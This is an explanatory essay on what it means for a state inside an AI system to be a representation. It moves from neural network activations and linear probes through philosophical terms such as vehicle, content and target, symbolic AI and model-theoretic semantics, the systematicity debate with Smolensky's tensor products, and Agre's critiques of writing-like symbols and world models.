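# What Counts as a Representation Inside an AI System

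## The terms needed to ask whether a state represents

A representation is something that stands for, or is about, something else, as a map stands for a region. In artificial intelligence, the word usually refers to states inside a program. Researchers write, for example, that a neural network represents the position of the pieces on a board, the person a text mentions, or whether a statement is false. Philosophers and cognitive scientists use the same word for states of minds and brains. According to *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025), their modern debate about what makes one thing be about another usually starts with the Austrian psychologist Franz Brentano in 1874. The debate continues, and it now extends to AI.

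*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, discusses the claim that the middle layers of an image classifier, a program that receives a picture and outputs a category ("chair"), represent the pose of the object in the picture, such as which way a chair is facing. The evidence is that a simple formula recovers the pose from the numbers in the middle layers, but not from the raw picture or the final output. The network was trained only to identify the category.

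The claim may mean that the numbers in the middle layers vary with the pose, that they hold the pose in a form a later stage could easily pick up, or that later stages do pick it up, so that altering those numbers would alter the network's answer. Baker and colleagues treat these as different conceptions of representation, in which a state carries information, is usable, or is used. The claim could also mean something stronger, that the state presents the chair as facing left and is therefore wrong if the chair faces right. Recovering the pose with a formula shows that the information is present and easy to extract. It doesn't show whether the network uses the pose, and a network that only has to output "chair" may not need it.

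### What is inside a trained network

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. A photograph enters as a list of numbers, the brightness values of its pixels, and passes through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A layer consists of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum; one common function replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Suppose a unit receives the numbers 0.5 and 2, and has the weights 3 and −1 and the constant 1. The sum is 1.5 − 2 + 1 = 0.5, so the activation is 0.5. If the second input rises to 4, the sum falls to −1.5 and the activation is 0. For a whole layer the calculation is

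$$h = f(Wx + b),$$

where $x$ is the incoming list, $W$ the table of weights, $b$ the constants, $f$ the simple function and $h$ the layer's activations.

Training sets the weights by running the network on many examples, measuring how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations are computed anew for each input. A claim about what a network represents can therefore be about the weights or the activations. "The network represents Paris as the capital of France" most naturally describes something lasting, which has to be in the weights. "The network represents this chair as facing left" describes a passing pattern of activations. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation I*, notes a similar contrast in psychology between stored representations, such as memories, and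 active ones, such as a current perceptual state.

A layer's activations form a vector $h$, an ordered list of numbers that one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Different photographs produce different points. The "simple formula" for the chair's pose is usually a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, $w \cdot h + c$. A researcher fits the weights $w$ on photographs of known pose. Geometrically, $w$ gives a direction in the space, and the probe measures how far along that direction a point lies.

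Language models, which learn to predict text, have the same ingredients in a different arrangement. The model splits a text into words and pieces of words, known as tokens, and looks up a vector for each one, several thousand numbers long in a large model. The layers then revise these vectors. In the usual design each layer computes an update and adds it to what was there:

$$h_{\text{next}} = h + u.$$

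Part of the update $u$ comes from attention, which brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens. Another part comes from units like those described above, which work on one token's vector at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. Each layer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it, so one running vector connects the first layer to the last. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, and many claims about what a language model represents are about this vector at a particular token and layer.

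### Vehicle, content, format, user and target

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives the example of the written sentence "roses are red", which consists of ink marks on paper and has a meaning that concerns flowers and their colour. Philosophers call the item that does the representing the vehicle and what it is about the content. The two have different properties, since the ink may be black although the content concerns red, and speech, which has no colour, could carry the same content.

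People who study neural networks often confuse a representation's vehicle with its content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a forum post by a philosopher, traces this confusion in the word "feature". A well-known 2020 paper by Chris Olah and colleagues describes features as parts of a network, joined by weights, which makes them vehicles. Elsewhere it describes "dog related features" that neurons recognise, which are properties of dogs and therefore contents. Whether a vision model represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things is a question about content, while whether it does so with single units or with directions in activation space is a question about vehicles. Vehicles can be quite abstract. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) takes up Shea's earlier suggestion that they are something like sets of points in the activation space of a group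 of units, so that no single unit need be a vehicle of anything.

A vehicle's format is the way it is structured, which determines what operations a reader or a machine can perform on it. A road map and a list of sentences could both give the distances between a county's towns, but in different formats. A driver can lay a ruler between any two towns on the map, while the list gives only the distances someone wrote down and whatever a reader can calculate from them. A fuel gauge has another format, in which the needle's angle varies smoothly with the fuel level. A sentence is made of separate words and has nothing halfway between "full" and "empty".

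Format matters because information can be present but not usable. Baker and colleagues point out that the signals leaving the eye contain the information needed to identify an object, but in a tangled form that requires much further processing. They compare this to an encrypted file, which one could say represents its original contents only for those who have the key. Whether a format is usable therefore depends on who or what uses it.

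The user (many philosophers say "consumer") is the person, process or later part of a system that responds to the vehicle. A driver who sees the needle near empty and looks for a petrol station is the user of the gauge. Martínez contrasts this with the rings of a tree. An onlooker can count the rings to learn the tree's age, but nothing in the tree reads them, so they represent nothing to the tree. A linear probe fitted to the middle layers of the classifier raises the same worry, because the probe is a user that the researcher has added. A user inside the network would have to be some later layer.

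The remaining term, target, is less common, but it makes sense of error. Suppose the needle has stuck at half while the tank is nearly empty. The content of the needle's position is that the tank is half full. Its target, the thing it is there to represent, is the fuel in this tank now. Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, defines error as a mismatch between content and target. His example is a chess program that looks a few moves ahead. At one step it needs a table of the position that those moves would produce, but it builds a table of a slightly different position, which happens to be a stalemate, and so it rejects the move it was considering. The table describes the stalemate correctly, and the error lies in using it for another position. Cummins argues that whatever fixes the target has to be independent of whatever fixes the content, since otherwise the two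 could never differ and error would be impossible.

A vehicle misrepresents when its content does not fit how things are, and many philosophers treat the possibility of misrepresentation as a mark of representation proper. The philosopher Frances Egan distinguishes this robust kind of representation, which allows for mistakes, from "natural meaning", the sense in which smoke is a sign of fire and tree rings are a sign of age. If a drought leaves a tree with fewer rings than it has years, the rings do not misrepresent its age. Human artefacts get their standard of correctness from their makers. Feser (2010), a blog post, describes the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, on which a faulty doorbell that rings with nobody at the door misrepresents because we gave it the function of showing that someone is pressing the button. Engineers give a fuel gauge its function in the same way. Nobody designs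 the individual activations of a trained network, so it is much less obvious where a standard of correctness for them would come from.

### Two questions about any candidate

Martínez separates two questions. The "representational status question" is what makes some things representations and others not, and the "content question" is what a given representation represents. Cummins (1989), in *Meaning and Mental Representation*, makes the same distinction between having any meaning and having a particular meaning.

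For the image classifier, the status question is why the middle-layer activations should count as representations when the power drawn by the chip running the network should not, even though that power may also vary with the picture. The content question is what the activations represent, assuming they represent something. They might represent the pose of the chair, or the slant of certain lines in the picture, which correlated with the pose in the training photographs. Neuroscientists face the same choice with cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Baker and colleagues observe that the activity of such a cell correlates with an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a scrap of texture, and that correlation alone does not favour any of these as what the cell represents.

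Researchers can answer the status question long before they answer the content question. For example, a region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and controls the frog's strike at prey. Researchers have known this for decades, but Baker and colleagues report that they still dispute what the region's activity represents and in what format. Some theorists, including Shea, think the two questions must be answered together. Philosophers have proposed several theories of content, which differ on what would settle the content question.

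### Senses of the word that leave no room for error

In mathematics a representation is a mapping that preserves structure. A group is a set of operations that one can carry out one after another, such as the rotations of a square by quarter turns. A representation $\rho$ of the group assigns to each operation an invertible matrix, in such a way that combining two operations corresponds to multiplying their matrices:

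$$\rho(gh) = \rho(g)\,\rho(h).$$

The quarter turn, for instance, gets the matrix $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$, and multiplying this matrix by itself gives $\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$, the matrix for the half turn. An assignment that breaks the equation is not a representation of the group at all, so it can't be a mistaken one. A road map also preserves structure, since distances on the paper are proportional to distances on the ground, but a map with a misplaced bridge is still a map of the county, though an inaccurate one.

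Machine learning uses the word "representation" more loosely. At its most permissive, according to Baker and colleagues, any non-constant function of some data counts as a representation of that data. In this sense, a photograph's average brightness represents the photograph, and so do the activations of every layer that the photograph passes through. This usage is helpful because engineers can compare representations without first settling a philosophical dispute. They can ask, for example, whether one representation is better than another at keeping everything a task requires and discarding the rest.

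The permissive sense of "represents" cannot account for error. If the classifier labels a wolf as a dog, its middle-layer activations are still exactly what the network's function gives for that photograph. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with a person wearing prism glasses that flip the incoming image. The wearer's visual system carries as much information about where things are as anyone else's, but the wearer reaches left for an object on the right. In the permissive sense, a cause and its effect also represent each other, whereas a map of Leeds represents Leeds but Leeds does not represent the map.

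People can easily shift from the engineers' sense of "representation" to the philosophers' without noticing. Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, summarise an argument by Nina Poth and Annika Schuster that AI's concept of representation differs fundamentally from cognitive science's in content, use and the ability to misrepresent, although people commonly assume the two are the same. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) finds this shift in the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", the claim that the internal encodings of different AI models become more alike because reality has a single structure. Similar encodings are a finding about representations in the engineers' sense, and the paper argues that they do not by themselves support so strong a claim about reality.

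### What calling a state a representation is supposed to add

Baker and colleagues ask whether a state is useful to the system that contains it. One can also ask whether calling the state a representation helps the person explaining the system to explain or predict anything that a purely causal description misses. This question is especially pressing for trained networks because the weights and the input fix every activation. Someone with enough patience could predict each output from arithmetic alone, without mentioning what any activation represents.

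Shea answers that, for the brain, such an account would leave out why a pattern of activity produces behaviour that suits the surroundings, which depends on the activity being about things in those surroundings. The parallel argument for the classifier is that "this direction represents pose" predicts what will happen when someone turns the chair, across photographs that may share hardly any pixel values. Sceptics reply that a causal account can do this too. In Sprevak and Fallon's summary, John Krakauer and William Ramsey argue that calling a neural state a "causal mediator", a link between stimulus and behaviour, brings the same benefits neuroscientists claim for calling it a representation. *What are we talking about?*, an essay in The Transmitter by a group of neuroscientists, philosophers and others, similarly doubts that the word "representation" adds anything where it only marks a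 correlation.

The sceptics have a good case on the pose example, because "varies with pose and affects the output" supports the same prediction. A difference is more likely to show up in explanations of failure. Replying to critics, Shea says that people with delusions get into difficulties partly because they radically misrepresent the world, while the effects of a brain lesion need to be explained in terms of the vehicles. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* imagines a network that wrongly treats two different inputs as the same and then outputs the wrong label, and suggests, with a "perhaps", that the misrepresentation helps explain the wrong label. A defender of the causal account can still describe that failure as one activation leading to another, but this description doesn't include the standard by which the first activation was wrong. The dispute is over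 whether an explanation of the network needs such a standard.

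## Symbolic expressions as AI's standard notion of representation

For several decades, most AI researchers took a representation inside a machine to be a symbolic expression, a structure built from discrete tokens by rules, much as a sentence is built from words. The machine stored these expressions in its memory, and their meaning was a fixed correspondence between their parts and things in the world. This conventional AI notion of representation, unlike looser uses of the word, includes an exact account of how something inside a machine can be true or false.

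### Newell and Simon's physical symbol systems

The best-known statement of the view is *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, the Turing Award lecture by Newell and Simon (1975), two founders of AI. They define a physical symbol system as a machine that produces a changing collection of expressions. A symbol is a physical pattern that can occur as part of an expression. Processes in the machine create, modify, copy and destroy expressions.

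An expression designates an object if, given the expression, a system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. A system interprets an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry out that process. On an ordinary computer, a file's name designates the file because the computer can use the name to open or change the file. A program's name designates a process, and the computer interprets the name when it runs the program.

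Newell and Simon add five requirements. A symbol can designate any expression, so its shape doesn't limit its meaning. Every process the machine can perform has an expression that designates it. The machine can create any expression and alter it in any way. Expressions last until something changes or deletes them, like ink on paper (the AI researcher Philip Agre later listed the properties that AI had borrowed from writing). The machine can hold a practically unlimited number of expressions.

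Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence, by which they mean intelligence of human scope. They compare the hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, from which doctors learned what kind of cause to look for, and they stress that it could be false. Their evidence was twenty years of programs that played chess or solved puzzles, psychological models of people thinking aloud as they solved problems, and the lack of any comparably precise rival theory.

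Of this evidence, the lack of a rival has held up least well, because today's language models are neural networks, and nobody writes facts into them as expressions. But they don't simply refute the hypothesis, because they run on general-purpose computers, which Newell and Simon consider closely related to symbol systems. The addresses in such a computer designate the places in memory that hold the network's weights, rather than Paris or France. So whether a language model is a counterexample depends on the level at which one looks for symbols, which the hypothesis doesn't specify.

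The definition of designation also leaves out misrepresentation. It defines designation in terms of access, and a file name either gives access to a file or doesn't. An expression can misrepresent something only if it has content that can fail to match the world.

### Smith's knowledge representation hypothesis

Knowledge has a content of this kind, and Smith (1982), in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, a doctoral dissertation at MIT, stated what he thought most AI researchers assumed about it. He called the assumption the knowledge representation hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, any mechanical process that is intelligent will contain structural ingredients that meet two conditions:

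- Outside observers naturally take the ingredients to represent, in the form of propositions, the knowledge that the whole process exhibits.
- Whatever observers take them to mean, the ingredients play a "formal but causal and essential role" in producing the behaviour that shows the knowledge.

Suppose a program answers questions about dinosaur habitats in a way that leads people to say it knows dinosaurs were warm-blooded. If the hypothesis is right, some ingredient of the program stands for the proposition that dinosaurs were warm-blooded and helps to cause the answers. The word "formal" means that the process working on the ingredient responds only to its shape. Smith's example is the Lisp interpreter, which returns 5 when given `(+ 2 3)` without understanding that the numeral 2 denotes the number two.

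Smith did not accept the hypothesis. He saw no reason to believe that knowing has to involve representations, and he was sceptical even of the weaker claim that one could build a knower out of them. He also complained that the field had left its central word, representation, "notoriously unspecified". A survey of researchers had listed more than thirty new representation systems under development, but the respondents disagreed about what representations represent. Most used the word for a relation between symbols and the world, even though the field called itself the representation of knowledge.

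His two conditions are still a demanding standard for a trained network. If a linear probe recovers the chair's pose from the image classifier, the classifier roughly meets the first condition, but whether it meets the second remains open. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why a process driven by the shapes of expressions should produce results that make sense under the meanings observers give them. Logic offers an explanation, which a small example can illustrate.

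### Three blocks, two facts and a rule

Imagine a stack of three wooden blocks, red on green on blue. A program stores two facts about the stack as lists:

`(ON A B)`
`(ON B C)`

It also stores a rule, in which the question marks indicate slots that any name can fill:

`IF (ON ?x ?y) AND (ON ?y ?z) THEN (ABOVE ?x ?z)`

A list in Lisp is a chain of memory cells. Each cell holds two addresses, one for an item and one for the next cell, so `(ON A B)` and `(ON B C)` take three cells each. The last cell of `(ON A B)` and the middle cell of `(ON B C)` both hold the address of the symbol B, so B is the same symbol in both facts. Newell and Simon modeled designation on addresses like these. They recalled that colleagues in the 1950s kept asking which list finally held the data, and that they found it strange that there were only symbols leading to other symbols.

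To apply the rule, the program compares the pattern `(ON ?x ?y)` with its stored lists. The pattern fits `(ON A B)`, so the program puts A for `?x` and B for `?y` throughout the rule. The other pattern is now `(ON B ?z)`, which fits `(ON B C)`, so C goes in for `?z`. The program then adds a new list to its memory:

`(ABOVE A C)`

It would have gone through exactly the same steps with nonsense words in place of ON and ABOVE.

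The meaning comes from an interpretation, an assignment that logicians specify separately from the rules for manipulating expressions. An interpretation $I$ gives each name an object and each relation word a relation. Here

$$I(\text{A}) = \text{red block}, \quad I(\text{B}) = \text{green block}, \quad I(\text{C}) = \text{blue block}.$$

ON gets the relation of resting directly on something, and ABOVE the relation of being higher in the same stack. One can write a relation as the set of ordered pairs of which it holds. With the blocks as described,

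$$I(\text{ON}) = \{\langle \text{red}, \text{green} \rangle,\ \langle \text{green}, \text{blue} \rangle\}.$$

In this model-theoretic account of meaning, an expression made of a relation word $R$ and two names $s$ and $t$ is true under $I$ exactly when the pair $\langle I(s), I(t) \rangle$ belongs to $I(R)$. So `(ON A B)` is true because the pair of the red block and the green block is in the set that $I$ assigns to `ON`. `(ABOVE A C)` is also true because the red block is higher than the blue one.

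### Where truth and error enter

Suppose someone puts the red block on the floor and the program receives no signal. Of the three blocks, only the green one now rests directly on another, the blue one. `(ON A B)` and `(ABOVE A C)` have become false, although nothing in the computer's memory has changed. A physical description of the memory would not show the error without the interpretation of the expressions and the actual positions of the blocks.

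A program can also make errors in its reasoning. Suppose it stores only `(ABOVE A C)` and infers `(ON A B)` because B is usually the block between them. If someone has replaced the green block with a yellow one, the program has drawn a false conclusion from a true premise.

Logic rules out errors of this kind by allowing only sound inferences. Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993), in *What is a knowledge representation?*, give the usual definition in terms of models. A model of some expressions is an interpretation that makes all of them true, and an inference from the premises $\Gamma$ to the conclusion $\varphi$ is sound if every model of $\Gamma$ is also a model of $\varphi$:

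$$\Gamma \models \varphi.$$

In the blocks example, $\Gamma$ contains the two facts and the rule. The rule is needed because the two facts could be true and the conclusion false if ABOVE meant "heavier than". In that case the rule would be false too. `(ABOVE A C)` is true on every interpretation that makes all three premises true.

Sound inference does not guarantee that the premises are true. Davis and colleagues argue that any description of the natural world leaves things out, so a system that reasons about it for long enough and broadly enough will eventually reach false conclusions, even if every inference is sound. They therefore think it can be sensible to accept some unsound inferences in exchange for speed. Many AI systems of the period did this, including the rule-based systems that imitated the educated guesses of human experts.

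More importantly, the model-theoretic account does not explain what makes one interpretation of the symbols the right one. Under a different interpretation, A is the blue block, B the green one and C the red one, while ON means "directly underneath" and ABOVE means "below". With the blocks back in their original stack, all the program's expressions are true under this interpretation too. The symbols and steps are unchanged, so the list processing gives no reason to prefer the first interpretation. Cummins makes the general point about the logician Alfred Tarski's theory of truth, from which this kind of semantics descends. The theory derives the truth conditions of whole sentences from what their parts apply to, but it does not explain why a part applies to one thing and not another. In practice the programmer decides what the symbols mean. The question of how they could have their meaning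 without the programmer became known as the symbol grounding problem.

### What symbolic expressions make possible

Although the conventional notion takes the interpretation of symbols for granted, it explains how a finite machine can represent an unlimited number of situations. Ten names and five two-place relation words give 5 × 10 × 10 = 500 simple expressions. If an expression can also occur inside another, as in `(BELIEVES ROBOT (ON A B))`, only memory limits the number. Each expression doesn't need a separately assigned meaning, because the meanings of its parts and their order determine the meaning of the whole. The tokens needn't resemble what they stand for. According to Cummins, their great advantage is that they can be the inputs and outputs of computations. He combines these two points to explain thought about abstract things. It is hard to see what would resemble a number, but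 people who calculate think about numbers by manipulating symbols.

Sound inference fills the gap in Smith's hypothesis. A process that responds only to shapes can still be reliable about blocks, because the rules for rearranging the shapes never lead from true expressions to a false one. This explains how such a process can produce behaviour that suits its surroundings, given true premises. *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of William Ramsey's *Representation Reconsidered*, mostly attacks talk of representations in newer theories of the mind, but it makes an exception for classical symbol-processing theories, where Ramsey thinks the notion has real explanatory value.

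An engineer can also inspect the contents directly. To find out why the program has the red block in the wrong place, the engineer can search the memory for lists containing A, find `(ON A B)` and delete it. A trained network has no comparable list to read. However, the lists are easy to read partly because the programmer used English words such as "ON". If the memory were full of arbitrary codes, a reader would first have to work out what each code was for.

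### Five roles for a knowledge representation

AI researchers who built such systems thought a good representation needed more than correspondence with the world. Davis and colleagues distinguish five roles that a representation plays. It is a surrogate that lets a system reason about things, such as bicycle wheels and chains, without handling them. It carries a set of ontological commitments, which are decisions about the terms in which to think about a subject. It is also a partial theory of intelligent reasoning, a medium for efficient computation, and a language people use to tell the machine things.

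Correspondence belongs mainly to the role of surrogate. Davis and colleagues illustrate it with the difference between a semantic net, a diagram of concepts joined by labelled links, and a graph, the data structure programmers use to store the net. A graph can contain any kind of loop, but a net describing a family cannot have a loop in its parent links, because nobody is their own ancestor. The net is a representation because of its correspondence to the family and the constraint that comes with it.

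Two medical programs show how much the ontological commitments matter. MYCIN represented diagnosis as rules connecting symptoms with diseases. INTERNIST described typical cases of each disease and matched the patient against them. Both could have used the same programming language, but they divided up medicine differently. A fact that was easy to state in one might have no obvious place in the other. The blocks program has commitments too. Its vocabulary has no word for weight, so it cannot check whether the stack might topple.

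A representation has a role in reasoning because logic permits far more inferences than anyone would want to make. From a statement P, for instance, one can infer "P and P", then "P and P and P", and so on. A useful representation helps indicate which inferences are worth making and organises its contents so that the machine can make them quickly. Marvin Minsky's frames, for example, bundled information about stereotyped situations, such as a child's birthday party, with advice on what to do if expectations failed. The logician Patrick Hayes claimed in 1979 that most of the idea was "just a new syntax for parts of first-order logic". Davis and colleagues reply that this is plausible only to someone who already assumes that a representation is nothing more than a language with a semantics.

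This list of roles is useful for trained networks because something can fill some of the roles without filling the others. Nobody writes an activation vector to tell the machine something, so the vector is not a medium of human expression. It could still serve as a surrogate inside the network, in a form that later layers can use quickly.

### The argument from systematicity

Neural networks became popular as models of the mind in the 1980s, under the name connectionism, and defenders of symbolic expressions had to say what networks lacked. The most influential answer came in 1988 from Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They did not accuse connectionists of doing without representations. Both sides, they point out, hold that some inner states stand for things in the world. The disagreement is about whether those states have parts arranged in a structure, as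 sentences do. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. This is no coincidence, so a theory of how the mind is built ought to explain it.
3. If thoughts are structured expressions, the explanation is easy. Both thoughts consist of the same parts in the same kind of arrangement, so a mind that can build one has all it needs to build the other.
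4. If thoughts are states of a network without such structure, there is no explanation. A network can have a unit that responds to John's loving Mary and no unit for the reverse.
5. So, at the level at which the mind represents things, it works with structured expressions.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network could be the hardware on which a symbol system runs, much as transistors are the hardware on which Lisp runs. *Systematicity redux*, a later restatement of their argument, presents connectionists with a dilemma. If they can't explain systematicity, their theory is inadequate, and if they explain it by building a symbol system out of a network, they have not offered an alternative.

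Many connectionists objected to the assumption about structure in the fourth step. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, note that there had already been numerous attempts to put structured representations into networks. The most developed reply came from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who showed how a pattern of activations could have a structure without containing separate symbols. He gave each possible part, such as John or Mary, a vector $f$, and each role, such as lover or loved, a vector $r$. Multiplying every number in $f$ by every number in $r$ gives a grid of numbers, the tensor product $f \otimes r$, which binds the part to the role. The representation of the whole thought is the sum of the grids:

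$$S = f_{\text{John}} \otimes r_{\text{lover}} + f_{\text{Mary}} \otimes r_{\text{loved}}.$$

Let John be (1, 2) and Mary (2, −1), and let the lover role be (0.6, 0.8) and the loved role (0.8, −0.6). The thought that John loves Mary is then the grid

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 2.2 & -0.4 \\ 0.4 & 2.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

No number in the grid represents John alone, but multiplying the grid by the lover vector gives back (1, 2), the vector for John, and multiplying it by the loved vector gives back (2, −1), the vector for Mary. Swapping John and Mary in the sum produces a different grid, which represents the thought that Mary loves John. A network that can form one grid can also form the other, so it is systematic in the sense the argument requires.

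Fodor, writing with Brian McLaughlin in 1990, was not persuaded. Wherever the sentence "John loves Mary" occurs, the word "John" occurs too, and a process can respond to it. The grid contains no token of John, only numbers from which one could compute John's vector, and they argued that something absent can't cause anything. They also objected that Smolensky had shown only that networks can be systematic, when he needed to explain why minds always are. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) reviewed the models that had appeared by then and found it generally unclear whether they met the challenge. *Systematicity* compared people with simulated networks of the period and reports that two widely used designs generalised less well than the human subjects, while tensor networks overcame this limitation.

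Fodor and McLaughlin's complaint that John is absent from the grid is weaker than it looks, because whether his vector makes a difference depends on the rest of the network. If a later layer multiplies the grid by the lover vector, the network itself recovers John and can act on the result. If only a researcher does the multiplication, John is like the chair's pose, available to a probe but perhaps of no use to the network. Systematic behaviour does not show which of these is happening. Present-day language models can answer questions about both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", and they might do so with something like Smolensky's bindings, some other structure, or a patchwork of more specific tricks. As Cummins points out, this is hard to find out because the arithmetic in a network with distributed representations operates on single activations, while the meanings, if there are any,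 belong to patterns spread across many of them. A classical program, by contrast, computes with the same items that have meanings.

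## Objections to taking written symbols as the model

In the late 1980s, several researchers and philosophers began to argue that AI's symbolic expressions were too much like writing, and that this had misled the field about what an inner representation could be. Some of their objections apply only to the features AI borrowed from writing, so they might not apply to other kinds of inner state. Others, if they succeed, apply to any state inside a head or a machine that is supposed to be about something outside it, including a trained network's activations.

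### Properties borrowed from paper

In *Writing and Representation*, an MIT working paper, Agre (1988) lists six properties that most AI research took symbols to have. On this view, symbols are objects rather than events. They are passive, so they do nothing by themselves, and static, so they stay the same until something changes them. They are structured, with discrete elements whose arrangement is meaningful. They are also visible, since a process can inspect them without altering them, and portable, since they can be moved unchanged to whatever uses them. A note on a sheet of paper has all six properties. Speech lacks most of them, because it vanishes at once and doesn't divide cleanly into separate elements.

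Agre traces the likeness to Newell and Simon's early work. They studied tasks such as cryptarithmetic, a kind of puzzle in which letters stand for the digits of a sum, and the solver's whole "world" is a sheet of scratch paper. Their models had no separate mechanisms for the paper and for the solver's short-term memory, so everything on the paper was always available to the program. Newell and Simon then invented list processing to run such models, and their lists had the same properties as the scratch paper. Agre's argument against this inheritance runs roughly as follows:

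1. Languages such as Lisp give symbols the six properties by means of pointers, the stored addresses that connect one memory cell to another.
2. Pointers are expensive, both in hardware and in computation.
3. Nothing in a head resembles paper. People invented writing because it let them do things that they could not do in their heads.
4. So the six properties are a poor guide to how people use symbols internally.

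Pointers require complex hardware because any pointer may lead to any object in memory at any time, while each part of a physical machine connects directly to only a few others. Engineers therefore have to build elaborate systems for moving data around. Pointers also require a lot of computation because there is hardly any limit on what they can lead to. A structure with ten slots, each of which could hold any of ten symbols, can be filled in ten billion ways, and a general reasoning procedure may have to search among them.

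A design isn't wrong just because it needs a lot of resources, and engineers still use such designs. The standard form of attention in a language model, for instance, compares every pair of tokens, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Agre's conclusion is therefore more convincing for brains, which cannot rewire themselves from moment to moment, than for computers.

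### Working out what a text is about

Agre also objects to the writing model's account of meaning. In the model-theoretic account, an interpretation fixes once and for all that A stands for the red block. Agre argues that positing a correspondence between the name "John" and the person John leaves out the work people must do each time to relate a text to a situation. His most detailed case is a videotape of two men, whom he calls John and Paul, assembling a sofa from a kit.

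John and Paul spent the first 12 of their 40 minutes reading the instructions and matching each line to the parts from the box. One sentence read "Secure each end with 3 1/4″ bolts, washers, and nuts." It doesn't specify whether a washer goes under the head of the bolt, under the nut or under both. The men put one at each end of every bolt. Much later they ran short of washers and realised their mistake.

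The viewers went through the tape frame by frame and found the moment when the mistake happened. While John was looking at the instruction sheet, Paul took a bolt out of its hole, put a washer on it and pushed it back in. Agre supposed that John had simply failed to notice. Suchman then asked what on the tape showed that the washer's position was an issue for the two men, as it was for the people watching them. The group went back over the tape and found nothing that did. John and Paul had thought about whether washers belonged under the nuts, but apparently never about whether they belonged under the bolt heads. Once John and Paul knew something was wrong, they had no difficulty reading the kit's diagram, which showed no washers under the bolt heads.

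Agre concludes that John and Paul used the instructions as an oracle, consulting the sheet when a question occurred to them and settling everything else with what they already knew about bolts and furniture. The sentence left many other matters open, such as which way the bolts should point and whether to double the nuts, but nobody would ordinarily call it ambiguous for that reason. Agre argues that John and Paul understood the sentence by any ordinary test, yet what they understood did not settle where the washers went, so understanding an instruction can't be the same as having a complete description of an action.

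Agre makes a similar point about reference with a shorter story. At 17, he was driving in the suburbs of Washington and saw a sign that read "Connecticut Avenue". He thought it named the road he was on, but it named the road at the next intersection. He knew that the words referred to Connecticut Avenue, but he didn't know how drivers connect such a sign with the roads around it.

A defender of symbolic expressions could accept all this about paper and road signs but deny that it applies to inner states. Agre answers with another story, about counting laps on a running track. He kept repeating a number to himself, say 23, but could not tell whether it was the number of laps he had finished or the number he was to say the next time he crossed the line. The number needed interpretation even though it was in his head. A program would not have this trouble if it kept the count in a variable that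 changed only when one instruction increased it at the finish line. Agre mentions such a variable only to deny that he had one. His story shows that inner speech needs interpreting, but the place of some other inner states in the machinery may fix how the system will use them. The objection therefore applies only to inner states that work like texts.

The sofa case also bears on plans, which AI researchers had usually treated as programs for an agent to execute. In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) contrast this view with the idea that using a plan is like following instructions in ordinary language. Suchman had already criticised the program view in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). She wrote that a person about to canoe through rapids may plan a course, but abandons the plan when it comes to the details and relies on skill.

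Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, found this implausible. Simon had co-authored the physical symbol system hypothesis. They observe that stunt performers credit their safety to planning, and that a canoeist who can't keep roughly to the intended route would be foolish to set off. More importantly, they say, most plans are strategies that choose each action in the light of current information. A good plan for the rapids includes what to do after drifting off course. They also point out that Suchman accepts that a plan may determine the canoeist's starting conditions. Their reply is a good answer to the charge that plans ignore circumstances, but it doesn't help with the washers, because a strategy can respond only to the conditions it includes, and John and Paul had no thought about bolt heads.

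### The regress of inner readers

Agre is equally critical of world models, which are internal structures whose parts and relations are supposed to mirror those of the system's surroundings. Philosophers have an old objection to explaining perception by a picture in the head. A picture does nothing unless someone looks at it, and looking at it requires perception. The explanation therefore needs a homunculus, or little person, inside the head, who needs another picture and another homunculus, without end.

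The computational reply is that reading an inner representation can take less ability than the whole system has. A programmer can divide the reader into simpler parts, and divide those again, until each job is simple enough for a switch. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this "discharging" the homunculi. In the blocks program, the pattern matcher reads `(ON A B)` just by comparing and copying addresses. A handful of logic gates can do that without understanding blocks, so the regress stops.

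Agre accepts that computation offers this way out, but he asks where the homunculus would work. It would need a copy of the world inside the head to read, and he coins the word "orbiculus" for that copy. He doubts that people have one. He had taken apart and rebuilt several derailleurs, the mechanisms that shift a bicycle's chain between gears, yet without one in front of him he could not explain how it changed gear or even list its parts. If handling derailleurs had built a model in his head, he should have been able to consult it. He regards the usual replies, that the model decays or that the head lacks capacity, as excuses to protect the theory.

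The derailleur example counts against detailed inner copies, but not against patchy ones. Vera and Simon expect an internal representation of a real scene to be highly incomplete and perhaps inaccurate. They also describe behaviour that is hard to explain without some representation of what is out of sight. If someone carries a chimpanzee to hidden food by a roundabout path in a familiar area, the animal will later take the most direct route back.

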